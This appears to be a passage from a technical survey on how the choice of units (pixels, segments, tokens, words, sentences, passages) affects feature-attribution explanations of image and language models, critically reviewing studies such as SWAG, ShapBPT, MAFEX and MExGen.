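The person can have a nonzero score even without a separate segment. If she shares a segment with the wheels, averaging gives both the same score, and she appears on the map as evidence for "car". More generally, k-means groups pixels with similar activations, but those pixels may affect the predicted class differently.

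Activations can still reveal groupings that a person would not think of. When Boubekki and colleagues clustered all the training images of birds together, one group contained heads, tails, eyes and, in one photograph, a watermark. This suggests the network may treat the watermark as a sign of a bird. Covering the watermark and running the network again would test this directly, but they don't report doing so.

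Numerical tests by Boubekki and colleagues don't show that NAS segments are more faithful than colour-based SLIC segments. On 1,000 STL-10 images, they hid the least relevant pixels first and measured the area under the curve, where larger is better. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, averaging over segments raised the area from 25.1% to 61.3% with NAS and to 69.3% with SLIC. Across methods, the two segmentations scored about the same. Boubekki and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the test, but it could also mean that following the network's activations brought no advantage.

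NAS did better at locating birds. For Grad-CAM++, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, they drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with a box people had drawn around the bird. The share of images in which the boxes overlapped by at least 70% rose from 9.9% to 31.0% with NAS, but only to 11.0% with SLIC. They report consistent improvements at this threshold, but with LRP and VGG16, NAS lowered the share from 44.9% to 36.7%. Like the malaria test, this one measures agreement with people's markings, not faithfulness.

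### Averaging gradients over regions

NAS is one of several methods that compute pixel scores first and then average them over regions. XRAI, from 2019, uses Integrated Gradients for the pixel scores and several overlapping sets of Felzenszwalb segments for the regions. It extends each segment by five pixels to include the object's edge. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (*SWAG*, 2021) found that XRAI took about 31 seconds per image.

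SWAG took less than 0.2 seconds because it runs the network forward and backward only once. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, using a variant called guided backpropagation, and averages the absolute values within each of about 300 SLIC superpixels. Hartley and colleagues also added the gradient to SLIC's coordinates, or used it in place of colour, so that superpixel boundaries fall where the network's sensitivity changes.

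They then used these superpixels in ordinary LIME, which nearly isolates the effect of the units. They ran the deletion test on ImageNet with 50 superpixels per image, where a smaller area under the curve is better.

| Superpixels drawn from | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Colour and gradient | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Gradient only | 0.082 | 0.099 |

The comparison kept the explained network, the explanation method and the requested number of superpixels the same, so it is some of the best evidence that regions based on the network can improve an explanation. But the deletion test may favour gradients. The raw gradient map, without any regions, scored 0.051 and 0.074, better than every region-based method in the paper, and superpixels drawn from that map may share part of its advantage.

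In a different test, Hartley and colleagues removed the most important pixels from every image and retrained the network on what remained. For photographs of birds, the gradient gave SWAG no advantage. It scored 0.173 with colour-based superpixels and 0.179 with gradient-based ones, where lower is again better.

Using more superpixels improved SWAG's deletion score, but with more than 200 to 300, SWAG became worse at locating objects.

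### Refining a grid or a tree

Except for DSEG-LIME at depth two, the methods so far fix their units before computing any scores. SHAP's partition method starts with the whole image and divides it while computing scores. It halves each rectangle across its longer side and concentrates on the rectangles with the highest scores.

The scores are Owen values. After the first cut divides the image into left and right halves, the halves are scored the same way as the two words in "not good". Each half's score is the average of its effect when the other half is visible and its effect when the other half is hidden.

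If the right half then splits into top and bottom, the method has to average the top's effect over four situations, because the left half and the bottom can each be visible or hidden. After d rounds of splitting there are 2^d regions with 2^d situations each, or 4^d effects to measure. Eight full rounds would produce 256 regions and require 65,536 effects. To stay within a fixed query budget, the method therefore repeatedly splits the region with the largest total score. When the budget runs out, the pixels in each remaining region share its score equally.

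The first cuts go through the middle of the image whatever it shows, so they split a dog in the centre into pieces. Separating the dog from the background may then take many more cuts. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring rule and the adaptive splitting but replaces the rectangles with regions from a binary partition tree, which is fitted to the image.

They build the tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance, defined as

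distance = (sum of squared colour ranges) × area × √perimeter.

All three quantities describe the region the merger would create. The colour term favours uniform regions, the area term delays large mergers and keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes. An image of 50,176 pixels takes 50,175 mergers, all done without running the classifier. SHAP's procedure then works down the tree from the whole image, splitting the regions with the highest scores.

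The regions still follow colour, not objects or activations, but the classifier's outputs determine which regions to divide. This avoids committing to one level of detail. However, because the algorithm chooses regions by their total score, it may never divide a region in which the scores of a dog's muzzle and its collar cancel out.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method in seven settings, including ordinary classification, object detection, facial attributes and defects in hazelnuts. On average, it did better than SHAP's rectangles on insertion, deletion and overlap with the marked object. The insertion and deletion results are the most relevant to the choice of units because both versions used the same scoring rule and query budgets, and because these measures don't assume that the classifier relies on the marked object.

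The overlap scores do rest on that assumption. Rashid and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the marked object and the evidence the model uses introduces no bias, because every method is tested under the same conditions. But those conditions can still favour regions that follow an object's edges, whatever evidence the model uses.

One experiment, described as fully unbiased, replaces the classifier with a function that returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct explanation is the object itself. This is a fair test for a model that uses the whole object evenly, but it can't show which regions would work best for a model that uses only an ear or a square patch of background.

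The preference study, like the one for DSEG-LIME, suggests that the new method's explanations are easier to read. Twenty people ranked four explanations for each of four images by how well they explained the prediction. The new method came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%.

### Backgrounds, parts and textures

The objection to object-shaped regions is weakest when the model relies on the background, because a segmentation network can outline the background too. *Beyond Pixels* gives an example in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified a photograph as "land mammal". DSEG-LIME highlighted a deer and, as the next most important region, the mountain behind it.

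Researchers can still dismiss weight on the background as an error. When Rashid and colleagues tested several methods on a Swin transformer, most gave considerable weight to the background, while their own method focused on the object. They describe the other maps as confused. But without knowing which parts of the image the transformer used, one can't tell whether their map removed noise or left out real evidence.

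When the model relies on part of an object, a hierarchy can help if its tree contains that part. The animal in the zebra example could be divided, but the banana could not. A tree that starts from single pixels can divide any region down to those pixels, although its regions may not match parts that people would name.

The effects of texture and colour are harder to isolate, because hiding a region removes its texture, colour and shape together. Hiding a segment that fits a striped leg exactly still can't show whether the stripes or the leg's shape mattered. Separating these effects would require changing one property and leaving the others alone.

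LIMEcraft allows this kind of edit. Hryniewska and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a mole that their classifier labelled correctly with a probability of 54.8%. After they changed the lesion's colour, the classifier predicted a benign keratosis-like lesion with a probability of 99.8%. Removing the hairs instead lowered the probability of the correct class to 33.5% and made melanoma the top prediction. The edits show dependencies that a map of regions could not, since an outline around the lesion would not have separated the effect of the hairs. However, this is only one image, and the classifier was right just 64.6% of the time.

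A fairer test of the units would use a cue the network is known to rely on. Sun and colleagues came close to this with backdoor attacks, which train a network to predict a chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. They removed the three highest-scoring regions from each of 250 images with a trigger and ran the network again. Removing EAC's regions reduced the success rate of one attack from 99% to 4%, compared with 57% for LIME's regions and 91% for KernelSHAP's. EAC also did best against the other attack.

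Here object-based regions helped to find a cue that was not part of the object, which suggests they can do more than confirm what people expect. But the CIFAR-10 images were only 32 pixels wide, so removing three large regions could have removed the trigger along with much of the picture. The trigger was also a separate pattern that a segmentation network might outline. A planted texture spread across the whole object, with no outline of its own, would be a harder test.

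## What happens when a word is split into several tokens?

A word is the closest match in text to an object-shaped region in an image, but a language model's tokenizer often splits words. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "funny" whole in the review "A mesmeric, funny film" but splits the rarer "mesmeric" into "mes", "mer" and "ic". Suppose also that an attribution method gives each piece a score of 0.2 and "funny" a score of 0.5.

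On a map of tokens, "funny" has the strongest colour. "Mesmeric" ranks above it if the scores of its pieces are added (0.6), but below it if their mean or maximum is used (0.2 in both cases). So which word seems to have done more to make the review look positive depends on how the scores are combined.

### Turning token scores into word scores

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) looks for the words that lead a classifier to label a news sentence as biased. It adds up the SHAP values of each word's tokens, because this preserves the additive property of Shapley values. But as with pixels and regions, each word's share of the total still depends on how finely it is split. If an effect occurs only when "not" and all three tokens of another word are present, that word's total score is three times the score of "not". If the tokenizer keeps the word whole, the two scores are equal.

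*DePass* (2025) reports scores for the same text with a word split into tokens and with the word treated as one unit. The method splits a model's internal state into one contribution per input unit and carries these contributions forward through the network. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, which add up to 7.43, while "Catalonia" as a single unit scores 6.38. The total for the whole input hardly changes (26.19 against 26.16), because each of the other five words gains about 0.2. In a second example, the token scores for "Danielle" add up to 1.30, but the whole word scores higher, at 1.85. Neither the sum nor the maximum of the token scores would have predicted the whole-word score in both examples.

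*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the maximum score of its tokens, so that it can compare each method's scores with the words that people marked. It describes the resulting evaluation as unaffected by differences in how words are split. Every method does produce one score per word, but that score can still depend on the split. For example, "mesmeric" might score 0.6 as one token but 0.2 as the maximum of three tokens.

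Random error also affects the rules differently. Suppose a word has no real effect, and its token scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the word has three tokens, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.17 for the sum and 0.06 for the mean. The maximum is also biased upward, because the largest of three such errors averages about +0.08, so split words tend to look slightly important even when they aren't.

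Gradient methods score every number in a token's embedding, so these scores must be reduced to one per token before tokens are combined into words. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares using the mean with using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Adding up norms favours words with many tokens, because the norm is never negative and an extra token can only raise the word's score.

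The choice of how to combine token scores may matter less for broad trends than for single words. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored whole examples in a prompt by combining their token scores, and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum. But an example contains many tokens, and the paper did not test words split into two or three.

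Splitting also affects what is explained when the model's output is a word. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains a model's predictions of the next word in a story, but if that word has several tokens, it explains only the prediction of the first. If the first token is "un", the scores are for predicting "un", which many other words share.

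### Hiding part of a word

Perturbation methods have a further problem, because the remaining piece of a split word may mean something else. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) give the example of a sentence about workers unloading ships, in which the tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading". If a method deletes "un", the workers are loading the ships. The score of "un" then measures the difference between unloading and loading, not the effect of removing the word.

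Some methods remove the token directly from the model's input instead of editing the text and tokenizing it again. In BERT-style vocabularies, the leftover "loading" is then a continuation piece, a separate token from the word "loading" with its own embedding. The model has rarely, if ever, seen this piece without the start of a word in front of it, so the change in output may partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

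Both problems disappear if one entry in the mask covers all the tokens of a word. The method then needs fewer masks, but it can't show whether "un" or "loading" mattered more.

For English, using words as units instead of tokens seems to have little downside. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) explained the outputs of a small model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The 100 inputs were sentence pairs and invented emergency-room notes. Delaunay applied four perturbation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, once to words and once to the model's subword tokens.

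One test, comprehensiveness, measures how much the predicted answer's probability falls after removing the highest-scoring units. Word and token results differed by at most 0.02 for all four methods. The other test, sufficiency, measures how much the probability falls when only those units remain, and a few of the differences between word and token results reached nearly 0.04.

This is weak evidence that the unit doesn't matter. Most common English words are single tokens, so the two kinds of explanation probably shared most of their units. Delaunay also tested word scores by removing words and token scores by removing tokens. These tests weren't equally hard, since even random scores did 0.02 to 0.05 better on comprehensiveness with tokens than with words.

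### Mapping tokens to morphemes

In Turkish, one word can carry the meaning of an English sentence, as "gelemedim" ("I could not come") does. Its morphemes, the smallest parts with a meaning, are "gel" (come), "eme" (inability) and "dim" (past tense, first person). One tokenizer splits it into "gel", "e", "me" and "dim". Deleting "e" leaves "gelmedim" ("I did not come"), and deleting both "e" and "me" leaves "geldim" ("I came").

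Yağız and Horasan (2026), in *Beyond the Token*, propose a method called MAFEX that scores morphemes. A morphological analyser finds the morphemes, Integrated Gradients scores the tokens, and a projection combines the scores:

φ_morph = A · φ_tok.

Here φ_tok is the list of token scores, and A is a table with a row for each morpheme and a column for each token. An entry is 1 if the token belongs to the morpheme and 0 otherwise, and every column contains exactly one 1. For "gelemedim", the second row is 0, 1, 1, 0, so the score of "eme" is the sum of the scores for "e" and "me". The projection is therefore the usual sum of token scores, taken for each morpheme instead of each word.

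MAFEX then replaces all the tokens of one morpheme at a time with padding and records how much the output falls. The final score gives the projected score a weight of 70% and this drop a weight of 30%.

Yağız and Horasan's only theorem is that if the token scores add up to the change in output, so do the morpheme scores. This holds for any grouping that puts each token in exactly one group, even a random grouping. The theorem sets no limit on how faithful token scores can be, so it doesn't prove, as they say it does, that treating tokens as independent units of meaning creates a "fidelity bottleneck" in languages like Turkish. It also doesn't cover MAFEX's final scores, because the falls recorded in the second step need not add up to the same total.

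The projection also assumes that every token lies inside a single morpheme. If the tokenizer had produced "gele" and "medim", the boundary between them would fall in the middle of "eme", and no table of zeros and ones could separate the part of each token that belongs to "eme". Because the projection only adds token scores together, it cannot divide the score of a token that is too large. Such a token can hide a negation completely.

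The paper's opening illustration splits "yapamayacakmış" ("reportedly, he will not be able to do it") into four tokens that nearly match its four morphemes. The token containing the negation already has the highest score, 0.6, so the example doesn't show a bottleneck.

The experiment used 20 hand-picked samples, each with a key morpheme marked in advance, such as the negation in a negative sentence. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the highest-scoring unit matched the key morpheme. DeepLIFT is another method that compares the input with a baseline. Random grouping is supposed to sum the token scores over groups with random boundaries.

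| Model | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | Random grouping | MAFEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 90 |
| BERTurk-Sentiment | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 95 |
| Cosmos-BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 95 |
| Kumru-2B | 0 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 85 |

The test favours MAFEX because the right answer is always a morpheme, the unit MAFEX uses. If the key morpheme is "eme", neither of the tokens "e" and "me" fully matches it, and Yağız and Horasan don't explain how a token could then count as correct. They estimate that a random choice would succeed in 25% to 50% of samples, so the token methods' scores of zero suggest that the scoring works against tokens, not that these methods are worse than guessing. A fairer test would count a token as correct if it lies inside the key morpheme.

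The random baseline is also odd, because random groupings of four models' token scores should give four different results, but all four are exactly 55%, as if the baseline didn't depend on the model. The paper also reports no results for the projection without the hiding step. For Kumru-2B, it attributes Integrated Gradients' failure to special tokens that mark the structure of the input. The projection leaves those tokens as separate units, so the projection alone can't have fixed that problem.

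Finally, the key morphemes reflect what people expect a model to use. To come closer to testing faithfulness, one could hide the chosen morpheme, separately hide an equally long stretch of other text, and compare how much the output falls in each case.

Another way to get scores for morphemes is to change the tokenizer. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) trained models on tokens that follow Turkish morphology, and its heat maps show strong scores on negations and other meaningful endings. The maps are easy to read, but they are illustrations from one type of tokenizer, so they don't show how its token boundaries affected the scores.

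### Do methods agree more on phrases than on tokens?

Two methods that highlight different pieces of the same word may be pointing to the same evidence. Kamp and colleagues extended this idea to short phrases, such as "the ships" or "are unloading". They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and explained its answers with six methods. A parser grouped the tokens into phrases, which the paper calls spans. Inputs averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 spans.

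A method counted as selecting a span if it ranked at least one of the span's tokens among the most important. In phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", one gradient method nearly always picked the noun. Another picked the determiner in 899 of those 1,951 cases, so the two methods often selected the same phrase through different tokens.

Average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on spans, on a scale where 0.5 means complete disagreement and 1 means complete agreement. Some increase is inevitable, because two methods can mark different tokens in the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues first estimated this effect by marking items at random, which gave an agreement of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. They concluded that agreement on spans had risen by more than chance would explain.

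A second baseline in the same paper suggests a different conclusion. It compares each method's scores with the same scores shuffled within the sentence. This keeps the number of selected tokens realistic, whereas the first baseline assumes four per sentence, fewer than most of the compared methods selected. Agreement between the original and shuffled scores was 0.56 to 0.60 on tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 on spans. This increase of 0.08 or 0.09 is about as large as the increase in agreement between real methods.

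LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, at 0.78 on tokens and 0.82 on spans, but their margin over the shuffled scores shrank from about 0.21 to 0.17. Larger units therefore made the methods look more alike without clear evidence that they had found the same signal. The comparison also goes straight from tokens to phrases, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from split words.

Kamp and colleagues doubt that adding up token scores within a phrase makes sense, because methods differ systematically in which kinds of word they score highly. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that methods also give higher scores to certain positions, which in BERT are mostly towards the end of the input. An extra split moves every later token along by one position, so it could change the scores of words that stayed whole.

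### Does the tokenizer affect faithfulness?

All these comparisons regroup a model's existing tokens. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared models that tokenize the same language differently. A multilingual model shares its vocabulary among many languages, so it tends to split words more often. In English, the multilingual XLM-R split 26.1% of words, while the English-only RoBERTa split 7.6%.

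They tested two multilingual and ten monolingual models on 15 tasks in five languages, with five attribution methods. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, scaled so that higher is better and 1 is the result for random scores. Explanations were generally less faithful for XLM-R than for monolingual RoBERTa models, but more faithful for multilingual BERT than for monolingual BERT models.

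Zhao and Aletras linked the gap in explanation quality between multilingual and monolingual models to fertility, the average number of tokens per word. The more the multilingual model's fertility exceeded the monolingual model's, the worse its explanations scored in comparison, with a correlation of −0.91 for comprehensiveness. But this correlation rests on only six points, from three languages in each of two model families. The three RoBERTa pairs had large differences in fertility and the three BERT pairs had small ones, so another difference between the families could produce much of the same pattern.

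Model size is one such difference. The calculation seems to use a larger version of XLM-R, since its English sufficiency gap of −0.300 matches the figure given for that version. The smaller version's gap is −0.143. Both versions have the same tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain why the larger one's gap is about twice as big.

A second experiment comes closer to separating the tokenizer's effect from the model's. Zhao and Aletras replaced the tokenizers of XLM-R and an English RoBERTa with that of a French RoBERTa, gave both models new embeddings to match, and tested them on French tasks. The table shows the results averaged over the five attribution methods.

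| Model | Tokenizer | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.24 | 1.51 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.19 | 1.37 |
| XLM-R | multilingual | 1.05 | 1.06 |

Giving XLM-R the French tokenizer closed about 70% of its gap to French RoBERTa on both measures. This is the best evidence that tokenization matters, but besides changing the token boundaries, the swap also replaced the embeddings and adapted the model to French.

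The measures themselves may also be sensitive to the tokenizer. Both remove or keep fixed percentages of tokens, and a token from a finer tokenizer contains less text. Zhao and Aletras also used "soft" versions, which perturb every token in proportion to its score. Before the swap, XLM-R did as well as French RoBERTa on soft comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the soft measures are less sensitive to tokenization. If so, part of the gap may come from the test rather than the explanations.

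Later results across languages don't follow the fertility pattern. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models on reviews and other opinion texts in six languages besides English. It kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and counted how often the kept tokens preserved more of the original output than an equal number of random tokens. GPT-2 needs about 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, yet its attention scores beat random tokens 65.4% of the time. For French, where the ratio is 1.8, they beat random tokens 15.8% of the time.

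Basu and Chakraborty conclude that tokenization does not predict faithfulness, although they still consider it one factor among several. They also used different datasets for different languages. When they replaced the French reviews with English ones translated into French, the result for GPT-2 rose from 15.8% to 37.6%, even though the language and tokenizer stayed the same.

High fertility (many tokens per word) strains the query budget of methods that mask tokens, such as TokenSHAP, a Shapley method for language models that Karakaya and Ercetin discuss. At GPT-2's ratio, a Hindi text has about eight times as many tokens to score as an English text of the same length. If the units are words instead, the number of scores doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

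No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tokenized the same text in several ways for the same model and compared the attributions, so the tokenizer's effect has not been isolated. A frozen model would be enough for a first test, because most vocabularies allow more than one split of a word, such as "funny" as one token or as "fun" and "ny". If the model's output stays the same, any change in the word's attribution score beyond the variation between repeated runs would come from the split. If the output changes, the model has responded to the unusual split, and a different score may be correct.

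Training models on the same data with different tokenizers would be closer to normal use. But the models' weights would also differ, so the comparison would need several models per tokenizer to show how much attribution scores vary between training runs alone.

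## Should a text be explained by its words, its sentences or its passages?

Whole words avoid the problems of split tokens, but they can still be too small for a long text. A film review of 230 words would get 230 scores, and an encyclopedia article could get several thousand. The next larger unit is the sentence, which can be scored by adding up the scores of its tokens or by hiding the whole sentence and running the model again. Interactions can make the two results differ, as they did for the bicycle's wheels. On real text, random error and the unnatural sentences left by deleting words also make them differ.

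### Adding up token scores or hiding whole sentences

Zafar and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both. The models classified film reviews (about 10 sentences each) by sentiment, abstracts (about 8) by the medical condition they described, and Wikipedia articles (about 117) by whether they sounded promotional. For each explanation, SHAP could use up to 2,048 masks plus two per unit.

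They explained each text ten times and used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the top quarter of the units overlapped between runs. When SHAP hid whole sentences, the overlap was typically 12 to 67 percentage points higher than for tokens, depending on the model and the texts. When they added up token scores to get sentence scores, the overlap ranged from 17 points lower than for tokens to 13 points higher, and it was lower in eight of 12 cases.

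The stability therefore came from estimating fewer scores, not from presenting the results as sentences. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024 possible masks, about half the budget, while 230 words have far too many to cover. Adding up the token scores afterwards doesn't remove their error. The gain was generally smallest for the Wikipedia articles, where even the sentences allow far more masks than the budget.

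Hiding whole sentences also produced better rankings. Zafar and colleagues deleted sentences in order of score until the predicted class changed. They had to delete 50% to 65% of the text when SHAP had scored the sentences directly, and 62% to 72% when the scores were sums. The direct scores did better in all 12 cases. The test favors them because it deletes whole sentences, as the direct method does, but a sentence score is meant to describe what happens when a whole sentence is removed.

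With token scores, deleting only 15% to 39% of the text changed the predicted class. This doesn't show that tokens are better units, because deleting a sentence also deletes its unimportant words.

Two further tests compared explanations of different networks. Zafar and colleagues expect similar explanations from two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and different explanations from a trained and an untrained network. With SHAP, sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second.

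The small number of sentences could explain much of the second result. For BERT and film reviews, the trained and untrained networks shared no top sentences in 49% of reviews and no top tokens in only 8%. The top quarter of a ten-sentence review is two or three sentences. Two random pairs out of ten don't overlap 62% of the time, and two random sets of three don't overlap 29% of the time. Random selections from hundreds of tokens nearly always overlap, so tokens look worse on this test even if their scores are just as sensitive to training. With Integrated Gradients, tokens did better on the second test in ten of 12 cases.

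### Text with missing words

Deleting a word often makes a text ungrammatical, which deleting a whole sentence usually doesn't. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary classifier that judges the sentiment of every normal text correctly but gives the opposite answer if the text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice" reverses its answer, so a perturbation method would report "was" as strong evidence for a positive review, even though the classifier never reverses its answer on normal text.

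To measure how unusual such texts are, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two altered versions of each, one with a random sentence removed and one with the same number of words removed at random. BERT turned every version into a list of numbers representing the whole text. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between the altered texts and the originals, which is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. The distance was 8.6 for the texts with missing words and 4.1 for those with a missing sentence.

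In a second experiment, they removed only five words or one sentence and trained a random forest to tell altered texts from originals. Guessing would be right half the time. Across four language models and texts from Wikipedia, Amazon, Reddit and the *New York Times*, the random forest was right 78% to 92% of the time when words were missing and 56% to 76% when a sentence was missing. Removing five scattered words was easier to detect even though sentences in the Wikipedia passages average about 27 words, roughly five times as many.

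Rychener and colleagues conclude that texts with a missing sentence remain normal input for a classifier. This conclusion is too strong for RoBERTa, where the random forest still recognised such texts 70% to 76% of the time. The experiments also measure how unusual a text is for the language model, not how often a classifier misclassifies it.

Their own method, GUTEK, scores sentences. It starts with the masks that hide the fewest sentences and fits an unweighted linear surrogate to the outputs. They tested it on QUACKIE, a benchmark in which a classifier decides whether a passage answers a question, and the explanation should point to the sentence containing the answer. For each of the benchmark's two classifiers, the table shows how well the selected sentences matched that sentence, with 100 being a perfect match. The token methods sum each sentence's token scores unless otherwise noted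 in the table.

| Method | Masked texts | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradient | none | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Gradient, maximum instead of sum | none | 66.3 | 80.8 |
| Random scores | none | 24.6 | 25.4 |

LIME had too few masks to do well here. The passages average 138 words, so even 100 masks are fewer than the number of scores to estimate, while GUTEK had ten masks for about five sentences. The shortage of masks doesn't fully explain the gap, because GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 masks on a random subset of the texts. Unnatural inputs may account for part of the rest.

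The gradient results suggest that token scores can still produce good sentence rankings. For the second classifier, adding up gradient scores worked as well as GUTEK without deleting any text. The benchmark can't show whether sentences are better units than words, since the correct answer is always a sentence. It is also valid only if the classifier relies on the sentence containing the answer.

Rychener and colleagues don't recommend sentences for every text. They suggest that words may suit short texts such as tweets, where words depend less on each other, and that paragraphs may suit long texts whose sentences depend heavily on one another. With sentences as the unit, a one-sentence tweet would get a single score, and a reader couldn't tell where in the tweet the evidence was.

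Both studies used BERT and related models, which are small and old by current standards. Missing words may affect larger generative models differently, so these measurements may not apply to them.

### From paragraphs down to words

The choice of unit matters more for generative models because their inputs are often long and every run takes a lot of compute. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) proposes MExGen, a method that starts with large units and divides only the most important ones.

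1. Divide the input into paragraphs or sentences. The user can exclude parts that need no score, such as the fixed wording of a prompt.
2. Delete some of the units and run the model again.
3. Turn the result into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, this is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. Otherwise it is a measure of how similar the new answer is to the original.
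4. Compute a score for each unit from these numbers.
5. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. Select the units that are among the k highest and also reach a set threshold.
6. Divide the selected units into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and score this mixture of units.

A parser finds the phrases from the grammar of each sentence. The experiments used sentences and phrases as units for summaries of news articles, and sentences and words for questions about shorter passages.

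Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the scores in three ways. Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but deletes only a few units at once and scales the number of runs with the number of units. The researchers suggest five or ten runs per unit. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by deleting only units close to the one being scored.

Suppose an article has 40 sentences of 25 words each. At ten runs per unit, scoring all 1,000 words would take 10,000 runs, while scoring the sentences would take 400. If the method then divides the top three sentences into words, it has 37 sentences and 75 words to score. These 112 units take another 1,120 runs, which brings the total to 1,520, about 15% of the runs needed to score every word. With leave-one-out, the two rounds need 152 runs, plus one for the original text.

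Dividing sentences into phrases before words can make the last step smaller. If each of the three sentences has five phrases of five words, the second round has 37 sentences and 15 phrases, and takes 520 runs. Dividing the top three phrases into words gives 64 units for the third round, which takes 640 runs. The total is 1,560 runs, almost the same as before, so the phrase level saves no runs here, and only 15 words have their own scores instead of 75. It would help more with longer sentences or if the user wanted to stop at phrases.

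To evaluate the explanations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those in the highest-scoring units, and measured how much the answer changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A larger area is better. PartitionSHAP, SHAP's partition method, works on spans of tokens when the input is text.

| Texts | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
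|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (short summaries of news) | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (longer summaries) | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

Every version of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where PartitionSHAP was about one point ahead. MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the units itself. With DeepSeek-V3 on XSUM, for example, MExGen's C-LIME scored 12.7 and the model's own ranking scored 10.5.

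The comparison with PartitionSHAP changes both the calculation and the units, so it can't show how much the linguistic units helped. The calculation does matter, since ordinary LIME did clearly worse than C-LIME in one experiment where Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave both the same units and number of runs. Testing the multi-level search would require a similar comparison, with the same calculation and number of runs applied to sentences only, to words only and to the mixture. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind the best version of MExGen, which suggests that a user with limited computation can start with it, as it needs the least.

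The search also does not solve the problem of unnatural text. Rychener and colleagues point out that finding the important sentences first reduces the number of masks, but that the method still has to delete individual words in the last step.

### What a coarse-to-fine search can miss

An important word never gets its own score if its sentence scores too low to be divided into words. Suppose a model calls a review positive, and the review contains the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess". If "superb" contributes 0.60 and "mess" contributes −0.55, with no interaction between them, the sentence scores only 0.05.

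If the review's other three sentences score 0.50, 0.10 and −0.30, rescaling changes those scores to 1, 0 and −1, and the score of the sentence about the acting becomes about −0.13. With a threshold of 0, the search divides only the sentences rescaled to 1 and 0, so it never finds "superb" or "mess", the two most influential words in the review. The same cancellation hid the dog's muzzle and the collar, but here it also determines where the method searches next.

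MExGen also leaves the sentence that scored −0.30 whole, because it selects units to divide by highest score, not by largest absolute value. It therefore doesn't divide the strongest evidence against an output. Someone who wants to know what nearly changed the model's answer has to select that sentence by hand, which MExGen allows.

Repetition causes a different error, as it did with the two dogs in the garden. If the second and thirtieth sentences of an article both say that a fire began in the kitchen, leave-one-out may give both a score of zero. L-SHAP has the same problem if the sentences are too far apart, because it only deletes units within a fixed distance of the one it is scoring. C-LIME may delete both, but it deletes few units at a time, so most of its masks leave at least one in place. Starting with whole passages doesn't help if two retrieved documents contain the same fact.

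A user can check for the first kind of error by dividing a few randomly chosen low-scoring sentences into words. In the article with 40 sentences, dividing one more sentence adds 24 units to the second round, or 240 runs at ten per unit. If its words have large scores of opposite sign, the sentence scores are a poor guide to which sentences to divide. This check can't detect repetition; to do that, the user would have to delete similar sentences together.

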